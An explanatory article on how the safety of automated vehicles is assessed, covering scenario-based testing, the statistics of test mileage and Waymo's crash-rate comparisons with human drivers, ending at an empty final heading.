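# Scenario-based and distance-based safety assessment of automated vehicles

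## What must be shown before a driverless car is released

An automated vehicle can do some or all of the driving itself. Engineers have two main ways to assess whether such a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. In distance-based assessment, they drive it a long way and infer its safety from the number of crashes or other events per mile. In scenario-based assessment, they infer its safety from how it handles defined traffic situations, such as a car cutting in ahead or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. These tests can run in simulation, on a track or on the road. Manufacturers and regulators use both methods, but they have come to rely more on scenario-based assessment before release.

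### Driving without a human fallback

The automated driving system (ADS) is the part of the vehicle that drives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain (ODD). The driving task covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination or route. The ODD is the set of conditions for which the developer designed the system, such as roads, speeds, weather, traffic and time of day. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, in any traffic, but without snow.

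The engineering society SAE defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in at once if the system makes a mistake. At Level 3, the system also watches the road, but a person in the car must be ready to take over within a limited time on request. A Level 4 system handles problems itself without needing a person to take over, so passengers don't need to pay attention and the car may be empty. It works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system has no such limit. The driverless taxis now on the road are Level 4.

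Removing the driver as a backup changes what a manufacturer has to prove. According to de Gelder (2022), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, traditional evaluations of driver assistance assume that a human can take control when the system responds badly and that designers can predict nearly all dangerous situations in advance. If a lane-keeping aid misses a faded marking, the driver corrects the steering and no harm results, but a driverless car has no one to correct the same error.

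In the standard hazard analysis for car electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the third rating as potentially problematic for a vehicle with no crew. Nobody on board can brake or swerve, although other road users still can.

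A human driver also decides when not to drive. A pilot stays on the ground in extreme weather, and engineers can assume that judgement when they argue that the aircraft is safe. Koopman and Widen point out that an automated driving system has to enforce its own operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. It should refuse a trip that would leave the ODD, and it needs an acceptably safe response when conditions change at short notice and put it outside. The usual response is to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, typically a stop in a safe place.

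Stopping has its own risks. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. Many of these vehicles had done nothing that looked dangerous, and some had stopped moving because they could not handle the situation. In a more serious case, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck them. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Koopman and Widen chose these incidents to expose gaps in the definitions of safety, so the selection does not show how often such incidents happen. It does show that a manufacturer who has demonstrated only that the car avoids collisions has not examined everything a driver must do.

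How safe a driverless car must be is partly a legal question. Under the European Commission's regulation, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The UN rules of June 2026 require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). These standards differ because manual driving includes driving by people who are tired or drunk, whereas a competent driver is presumably neither. A claim that an ADS is safe means little without a stated acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk or performance that the system must meet.

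### Verification, validation and faults

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes verification as testing whether the finished system meets the requirements its developers wrote down earlier. Validation checks that the system is safe in real use. The standards body ISO (2022) defines it as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria with enough confidence.

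A system can pass the first check and fail the second. One of ISO's examples is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance behind the car in front. If the specification of that distance is incomplete, the car may follow too closely while doing exactly what its developers specified. A more careful specification would fix this case. But Menzel and colleagues think it is impossible to write a complete set of requirements for the higher levels of automation, and if they are right, verification alone will never be enough.

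The same gap appears when engineers sort hazards by cause. Some hazards come from faults, such as a failed sensor or a programming error that makes the software depart from its design. Engineers deal with these under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. Other hazards arise without any fault, either because the specification is incomplete, as with the cruise control, or because the technology has a limit, such as the range of a radar. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers these hazards. Its 2022 edition extended the standard to every level of driving automation.

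An insufficiency does no harm until something in the surroundings, which ISO calls the triggering condition, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on an open motorway. The insufficiency is poor object classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. The braking then causes harm only if, for example, a driver close behind cannot stop in time. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi crash that seems to fit this pattern. The robotaxi was following an articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software kept only the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the rear half.

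ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups, by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead the system to behave hazardously. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer evaluates the risk and changes the system until that risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because the developer can't write specific tests for them. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard requires the developer to use statistical testing to show, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criterion. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann also warn that a long list of hazardous scenarios can carry less risk than a short one, because risk depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the resulting harm is.

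Koopman and Widen argue that this scheme assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before the vehicles go on the road. This may not hold because traffic changes. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues observe in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) that a list of scenario types that is complete when engineers draw it up may be incomplete by the time of release. New kinds of vehicle appear, lawmakers change the rules, and human drivers start to behave differently around automated cars. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to define, before release, how they will monitor the system in the field.

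### Scenes, scenarios and a car that cuts in

In ISO's vocabulary, a scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, the light, and where everyone is at one moment. A scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by what the people and vehicles in them do. It may also include goals, such as staying between the lane markings. A test case is a scenario with criteria for passing and failing.

Menzel and colleagues noticed that people working on the same vehicle need scenarios in incompatible forms. Safety experts who are looking for hazards want plain language that they can discuss and alter. Engineers writing technical requirements need physical quantities with ranges, and a simulator can run nothing until every quantity has a value. Their solution was to describe scenarios at three levels, each derived from the one before:

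- A **functional scenario** describes a type of situation in words, using an agreed vocabulary. Many authors simply speak of a scenario type, and de Gelder of a "scenario category".
- A **logical scenario** turns those words into parameters and gives each one a range. It can also give a probability distribution for a parameter, and can state how parameters depend on one another.
- A **concrete scenario** has a single value for every parameter, so that engineers can run it.

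Their example is a car following a truck round a motorway bend. At the logical level, the bend is described by its radius, the lanes by their width and the vehicles by their positions along the road. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the road than the car. Later authors, including Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, add an "abstract" level between the functional and logical levels, where the description is formal but does not yet have parameter ranges.

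The cut-in is a useful running example because it is common, easy to picture and sometimes dangerous. An ADS is driving along a motorway at a steady 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a slower car in the next lane moves into the space ahead of it. Three parameters describe the main features of this scenario. The relative speed is how much faster the ADS vehicle is travelling than the other car. The gap is the distance between the two along the road when the other car starts to cross the lane marking. The lateral speed is how quickly that car moves sideways. The figures in the table are illustrative and do not come from traffic data.

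| Level | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car from the next lane cuts in ahead of the ADS vehicle |
| Logical | Relative speed 0 to 15 m/s; gap 5 to 80 m; lateral speed 0.3 to 2.0 m/s |
| Concrete | Relative speed 10 m/s; gap 30 m; lateral speed 1.0 m/s |

In the concrete version, the ADS vehicle closes the 30-metre gap at 10 metres per second. If neither car changed speed, they would collide in three seconds, which is called the time to collision (TTC). With a gap of 10 metres and everything else the same, the TTC is one second. Both cases belong to the same functional scenario, but the first requires moderate braking, while in the second no driver may be able to avoid a collision. The lateral speed determines how much warning there is. At 1 metre per second, a car 1.8 metres wide takes nearly two seconds to cross the line, and at half that speed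 it takes almost four.

Reichenbächer and colleagues, who work with recordings from production Mercedes cars, found the same limit in verbal descriptions. In one of their recordings, a car overtakes, moves into the lane ahead of the recording vehicle and slows down, then speeds up again and leaves the lane. A computer can use this description to find similar cut-ins in other recordings, but without speeds and distances it is little help in judging how dangerous they were. So the researchers fitted curves to the cars' positions over time, which they can use to reconstruct the event in a simulator. In the table, by contrast, the other car never brakes after cutting in. Testing for this braking requires a fourth parameter, and including a wet road would require a fifth.

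Neurohr and colleagues describe the relation between the levels mathematically. If a logical scenario has *n* parameters with ranges *V*₁ to *V*ₙ, its parameter space is the product *V*₁ × … × *V*ₙ, minus any combinations that the scenario's conditions rule out. For the cut-in, this space is a three-dimensional box, and each point inside it is a concrete scenario. Because the box contains infinitely many points, testers can run only some of the scenarios, and any conclusion about the rest is an inference.

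### The evidence and the safety case

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes five sources of evidence about an automated driving system, following an assessment method developed at the United Nations. In simulation, engineers run the driving software, or a model of it, through large numbers of concrete scenarios. They must show separately that the simulated sensors, vehicles and people are realistic enough. On a test track, they test a real vehicle with dummy cars and dummy pedestrians in far fewer staged scenarios. On public roads, they test it in ordinary traffic, and the results include miles driven and events per mile, although proving safety this way takes a very large number of miles. An audit examines the manufacturer's procedures, test tools and safety management. In-service monitoring begins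 after release, when the manufacturer collects and reports safety events from vehicles in use.

The manufacturer brings this material together in a safety case. Koopman and Widen quote UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. The argument must explain how the test results support the claim of safety, so the results alone are not a safety case. The manufacturer uses the safety case first to decide whether the vehicle is ready and then to persuade the approval authority. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, invited comments in January on a draft UN regulation that already included a valid safety case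 among its requirements. Under UL 4600 the manufacturer also defines what "safe" means for its vehicle, so a reader has to examine that definition before weighing the evidence.

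## How many test miles a safety claim needs

A distance-based assessment compares the rate of crashes or deaths in a test with an acceptable rate. In the simplest case, nobody dies during the test. This does not prove that the vehicle is safe, because a dangerous vehicle can complete a short test without a death by luck. The required distance depends on how unlikely the assessor wants such a result to be.

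### A test without a death

Suppose the highest acceptable rate is *R* deaths per mile, and a vehicle has exactly this rate. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *R*. If every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects another, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Rn*) when *R* is small. A more dangerous vehicle has a smaller chance. An assessor who wants confidence *C* chooses a distance that a vehicle at the limit would survive with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

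e^(−*Rn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

At 95% confidence, the required distance is −ln(0.05)/*R* = 2.996/*R*, or about 3/*R*. The 95% means that a vehicle worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing this clean record, not that the vehicle is 95% likely to meet the limit.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock put this rate into the formula and found that 95% confidence would require 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A confidence level of 50%, which carmakers sometimes accept for individual components, would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million. At 95% confidence,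 a single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The European Commission's regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. The same formula gives 2.996/10⁻⁷, or about 30 million hours without a death. The 100 cars would need 34 years and, at 25 miles per hour, would cover 750 million miles. This is nearly three times the RAND distance because the European limit at that speed equals only 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At 60 miles per hour, it would be below 0.2.

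### Measuring the rate

A test without deaths shows only that the death rate is below some limit. To estimate the rate, the assessor has to count deaths, and the estimate becomes more precise as the count grows. A count of *x* random events typically varies by about √*x*, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, *x* must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would drive 8.8 billion miles before it caused that many.

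Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers is even harder when the difference is modest. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 5 billion miles for a statistically significant result. But random variation would hide the improvement in half of all tests of this length. An 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) requires 11 billion miles. Both figures are in the RAND report, so anyone quoting either should also state the power. Detecting a 5% improvement with 80% power requires 215 billion miles.

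Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so safety claims about them need fewer test miles. The distances below are for 95% confidence, and those in the last row also assume 80% power.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
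| Miles to estimate this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### The approval trap

Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reached similar distances for German motorways. They published their statistical method in a 2015 book chapter and presented it with a colleague that November. *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Winner, Graupner and Wachenfeld, 2015) starts from official figures that imply one fatal accident per 660 million km on the Autobahn. Across all German roads, there is one per about 210 million km. An average driver covers 770,000 km in a lifetime, and only about one driver in 450 causes a fatal accident.

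By the zero-event formula, 2 billion km of motorway driving without a fatal accident would show that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. A vehicle exactly as safe as they are would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and a vehicle would need to be more than four times as safe to have an even chance. A test that gives a less safe vehicle a fair chance must allow for some fatal accidents, so it must be longer. For a vehicle twice as safe as human drivers, Winner and colleagues estimate that the test must cover about ten times the average distance human drivers travel between fatal accidents, or 6.6 billion km on the motorway.

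Manufacturers of driver assistance systems could rely on endurance tests of 1 to 10 million km because a driver remained responsible. For a driverless car, the same approach would take hundreds or thousands of times that distance before release, but a fleet could realistically cover it only after release. Winner and colleagues call this the approval trap. Engineers may have built a vehicle that is safer than human drivers, but they have no accepted way to prove it, so the authority cannot approve it.

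In their talk, they also asked why nobody demands such distances from ordinary cars. The reason is that the approval authority examines an ordinary car's brakes and steering, but not how its driver reads traffic and decides what to do. In an automated vehicle, those skills are part of the product.

### What the formula takes for granted

These distances are already impractical, and the assumptions behind them tend to make them too short. The formula assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout testing, but developers revise the software during a test programme. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. In *Driving to safety*, the journal version of the RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concede that improvements during a test lasting years may require even more miles.

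An assessor cannot simply assume that a revision has made the vehicle safer and that the old miles therefore understate its safety. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault might do. The only way they see to become confident in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. After a fatal crash during testing, the manufacturer will probably have to change the software, which weakens the evidence from all the miles before the crash.

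The test miles must also resemble the driving that the vehicle will do within its ODD, with a similar mix of streets, weather, traffic and times of day. In Germany, fatal accidents are about three times as frequent per kilometre on the whole road network as on motorways, so a good motorway record would make a vehicle that will also drive in towns look safer than it is. If a tenth of future driving will be in heavy rain and the test cars were never driven in rain, the record supports no claim about that tenth. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment into a figure for another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software.

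The formula also treats miles as independent, which is an approximation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept it as reasonable in many practical situations but acknowledge that it may fail. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a storm or an unfamiliar road layout that causes one car to fail may cause several to fail on the same day. One crash can also kill more than one person. As an extreme example, suppose that deaths always came in groups of three. A vehicle at the human death rate would then have a 37% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, instead of the 5% that the formula gives.

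Finally, the human rate in the formula has to be a fair comparison. RAND's figure covers every kind of motor vehicle on every kind of road. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate, so leaving them out would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. The benchmark also changes over time. In 1994 the US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and 173 million miles without a death would have been enough. Records of less serious crashes are incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles once unreported crashes are included. A company that records every minor crash will therefore compare badly with human drivers if the human rate counts only reported crashes. None of these averages describes the competent driver that the UN rules use as their standard.

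### Learning from lesser events

Because deaths are so rare, developers look for more frequent events that might stand in for them, most obviously minor crashes. The zero-event formula requires 1.6 million miles for reported crashes and 3.9 million for reported injuries. Robotaxi fleets have since driven far more than either distance, mostly in commercial service.

Google's early test fleet illustrates how little a short record can show about deaths. Between 2009 and 2015, its cars drove about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none fatal. Human drivers would have been expected to cause one reported injury and 0.014 deaths over the same distance, at average US rates. The fleet was therefore almost certain to have no fatal crashes, whether or not its cars were safe. A separate analysis cited by Kalra and Paddock found that the fleet might have fewer crashes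 with only property damage, but it could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

To estimate a death rate from minor crashes, an assessor must assume a known ratio between the two. Decades of records supply that ratio for human drivers, but an ADS may have a different one. An ADS never gets distracted in slow traffic, so it could avoid most of the minor crashes that people have and still misidentify a rare object at motorway speed. A low rate of minor crashes is therefore evidence about deaths only if there is some further reason to think that the same weaknesses cause both.

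Disengagements are even more frequent. In a disengagement, control passes from the ADS to the safety driver, for example because the software has failed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project. They fitted statistical models to predict how the disengagement rate would change, compared the forecasts with what happened next and corrected the models accordingly. They recommend the corrected models for planning tests but not for judging safety.

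Disengagement counts can mislead, partly because of how people behave. As the software improves, the safety driver trusts it more, watches less closely, and may miss moments when a takeover is needed. Disengagements then fall while some of the danger remains. A company that expects the public to judge it by disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them directly, for instance by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is not safer.

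Testing and repairing software brings diminishing returns, even when every failure is recorded perfectly. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only almost fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving many faults that each appear very rarely, so removing one hardly changes the overall failure rate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A vehicle's record could likewise improve quickly at first and then hardly at all, with the dangerous rare cases still present.

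### Counting what engineers already know

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers already know about the vehicle. They have analysed the design, run simulations and perhaps verified a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor states a degree of belief in the vehicle's safety before the road test and then updates it with the results.

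A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate, and few engineers could justify such a detailed belief. When the data contain few or no deaths, arbitrary details of that belief can decide the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the vehicle already meets an engineering goal of a death rate no higher than *ε*, and the lowest death rate any real vehicle could achieve. Of all the detailed beliefs compatible with these statements, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

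When nobody dies in the test, the least favourable belief is easy to describe. It places the probability *θ* exactly at the goal *ε*. It places the rest just above the rate *p* that the manufacturer wants to rule out, where an unsafe vehicle is hardest to tell from a safe one. After *n* clean miles, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is then at least

*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

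Setting this equal to *C* and solving for the distance gives

*n* = [ln(*C*/(1 − *C*)) − ln(*θ*/(1 − *θ*))] / (*p* − *ε*)

In Zhao and colleagues' example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. If the engineers start 90% confident that they have met the goal, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the vehicle's rate is no higher than *p*. If they start at 50%, they need 273 million, almost the same as RAND's 275 million. If they start at 10%, they need 476 million.

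The reduction in test miles comes entirely from the initial belief. An engineer who began with 95% confidence would need no road test. The result therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence that a new vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on a backup system simple enough for conventional verification, on simulations, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence proved sound. Such a history barely exists for driverless cars, and engineers still lack a way to prove that software built by machine learning is correct. Even with 90% initial confidence, the 100 cars in RAND's example would have to drive for more than three years on one version of the software.

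A death during the test greatly increases the mileage this method requires. To claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the manufacturer would need 1.15 billion miles under an analysis that initially treats all possible rates as equally likely. The conservative method, starting from 90% confidence in the goal, requires 3.9 billion. The least favourable belief now places that 90% on a vehicle that would almost never kill anyone, so the death shifts belief heavily towards the unsafe alternative.

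Engineers can also use the method to carry evidence from one software version to the next, or from one city to another. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, engineers who are 99% sure that the new one is no worse need about 19 million more. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because their strong belief about meeting the goal applied only to the old version, and for the new one they have only the weaker belief that it is no worse. Developers who update often would thus need very convincing evidence that each update did not reduce safety, which is slow to gather from road miles.

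### From miles to scenarios

Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar position more than twenty years before the RAND report, in their work on software for aircraft and industrial plants. Combining tests with other evidence supported stronger claims than testing alone, but still could not establish the extreme reliability that some applications demanded. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny that they ever meant to set a fixed numerical limit, and say that the claims an assessor can support depend on the system and the evidence. They also observe that fast computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt from the amount of testing to the trustworthiness of the test set-up.

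Simulation is also central to how automotive engineers have tried to escape the approval trap. Most miles on a motorway contain nothing that would distinguish a good driver from a bad one. *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes the scenario-based approach as discarding these miles and concentrating on selected traffic situations. A test fleet may wait a long time for a car to cut in ahead with a one-second time to collision. In a simulator, engineers can stage that cut-in thousands of times and repeat all of the tests after each software update. But they have to show that the simulation is realistic and that they have chosen the right situations. To estimate a crash rate per mile, they must also know how often each situation occurs in traffic.

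In 2015, engineers still lacked much of this knowledge. Winner and colleagues listed what was missing, including which test cases represented the worst conditions, how to recognise a critical situation in data, how the surroundings affected the sensors and whether the simulation models were valid. They proposed to learn step by step, using simpler automated functions on the road to collect situations and sensor recordings for testing more advanced ones. The new software could also run in the background while a person drove the car, so engineers could see what it would have done without putting anyone in danger.

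The German research project PEGASUS began work on this problem in January 2016, with support from the federal economics ministry. Its 17 partners included carmakers, suppliers, a technical inspection company and Winner's university. They set out to establish how well an automated vehicle should perform and how a manufacturer could prove that it met that standard. Their main example was a system that drives on motorways, the same setting as the 6.6-billion-kilometre estimate. By the end of the project in 2019, they had developed a method for turning traffic recordings, crash data and expert knowledge into a database of logical scenarios, from which engineers could derive concrete tests for the simulator, the track and the road.

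## What the miles driven by robotaxi fleets show

When Kalra and Paddock calculated that a safety claim about deaths could take 275 million miles of driving, no company was close to that distance. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, enough to detect moderate or large differences only in minor collisions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had almost reached 275 million miles, having driven 271.3 million without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas.

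On its public data hub, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58. The injury result has been stable as the fleet has grown. The two reductions were 82% and 92% in Waymo's March 2026 release, which covered 170 million miles, and 82% and 94% in its June release, which covered 220 million.

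Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. With the usual statistical allowance for rare events, that count is compatible with a true reduction of 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the severity.

### How the human benchmark is built

Robotaxi operators report a far larger share of their crashes than human drivers do. A federal order requires the operators to report crashes to the road safety agency NHTSA, and until June 2025 it covered even slight contact. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported.

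Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both kinds of record capture fairly well: injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments. It calculates human crash rates from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and, because its own freeway mileage is still small, only surface streets. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but leaves the other rates uncorrected. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city and are generally higher in dense areas. Waymo's researchers published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues covering 56.7 million miles.

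The correction for unreported crashes raises the human injury rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67, which includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported, is still 74% lower than the uncorrected human rate.

The benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is calculated like a single driver's, by dividing the crashes its vehicles are in by the miles they drive. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. RAND's figure of 190 per 100 million miles counts crashes, so a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash almost twice as often.

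Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked, because police databases do not count such vehicles either. This keeps the comparison fair but narrows it. For example, if a robotaxi braked suddenly and a cyclist fell while swerving around it, Waymo would not count the fall.

### A second way to handle unreported crashes

In *Rise of the machines* (2026), IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger reduced the robotaxi crash count instead of raising the human count. They read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

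Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of about 81%. Waymo's data hub gives much higher rates, 0.67 and 3.77, but nearly the same reduction, 82%. The two sources treat unreported crashes in opposite ways, so neither treatment is likely to have created the reduction. The IIHS result rests on only 14 Waymo crashes and leaves out seven whose severity was unknown. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%. The researchers also relied on Waymo for the mileage and on the operators for the crash descriptions.

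### San Francisco and the other cities

The table shows figures from Waymo's data hub for injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026. The last column shows what Teoh and colleagues found for all crashes that a person might have reported, up to the end of 2024.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Difference | Difference in Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
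| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | – |

The Austin figure in the last column is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, too few to tell us much. Waymo does best in San Francisco by its own comparison but, Austin aside, worst there in the IIHS study. This is partly because the two columns count different crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS rates also show a larger reduction in San Francisco, of 76%. Another reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the human crash rate for the whole urbanised region, including Oakland, while Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco itself. Waymo's own benchmark gives most weight to the streets its cars use most.

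Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the benchmark largely determines Waymo's apparent safety advantage in each city. On 24 September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, counting one person for each crash avoided. Multiplying each city's rates by its mileage puts almost 500 of the 841 avoided crashes in San Francisco. In the other four cities combined, Waymo's crash rate is 73% below the human benchmark.

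The benchmark on the data hub does not adjust for time of day. This probably makes Waymo's record look worse, because Waymo does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a peer-reviewed Waymo study that matched human and robotaxi driving by place, day and hour. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than the matched benchmark, with 53% of the reduction occurring between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

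Raw crash counts can mislead while a fleet is growing because they don't account for the additional miles driven. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled, although its crash rate per mile had fallen.

### Average drivers and empty cars

Critics object that the average crash rate is a low standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below the average does not by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change the safety of the roads as they are. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Assessing a car against the competent driver in the UN rules requires a model of how that driver would react in a given situation.

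The human average also includes old cars with fewer safety features, so the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. Insurance claims do not depend on anyone calling the police, so this result supports the crash comparisons.

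A more serious objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, and a crash is less likely to injure someone when one of the cars has nobody in it. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all US operators. About 28% of the driverless crashes in that comparison involved an injury, against 66% of the human ones. For robotaxis with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. If the same adjustment applied to Waymo's injury rate, its 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 72%.

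Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also 82% below the benchmark. This is a good reply because it suggests that the cars have fewer hard collisions, as well as fewer occupants who could be hurt.

Crash rates also leave out harm without a collision, such as the delays to emergency crews in San Francisco.

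### Three expected deaths

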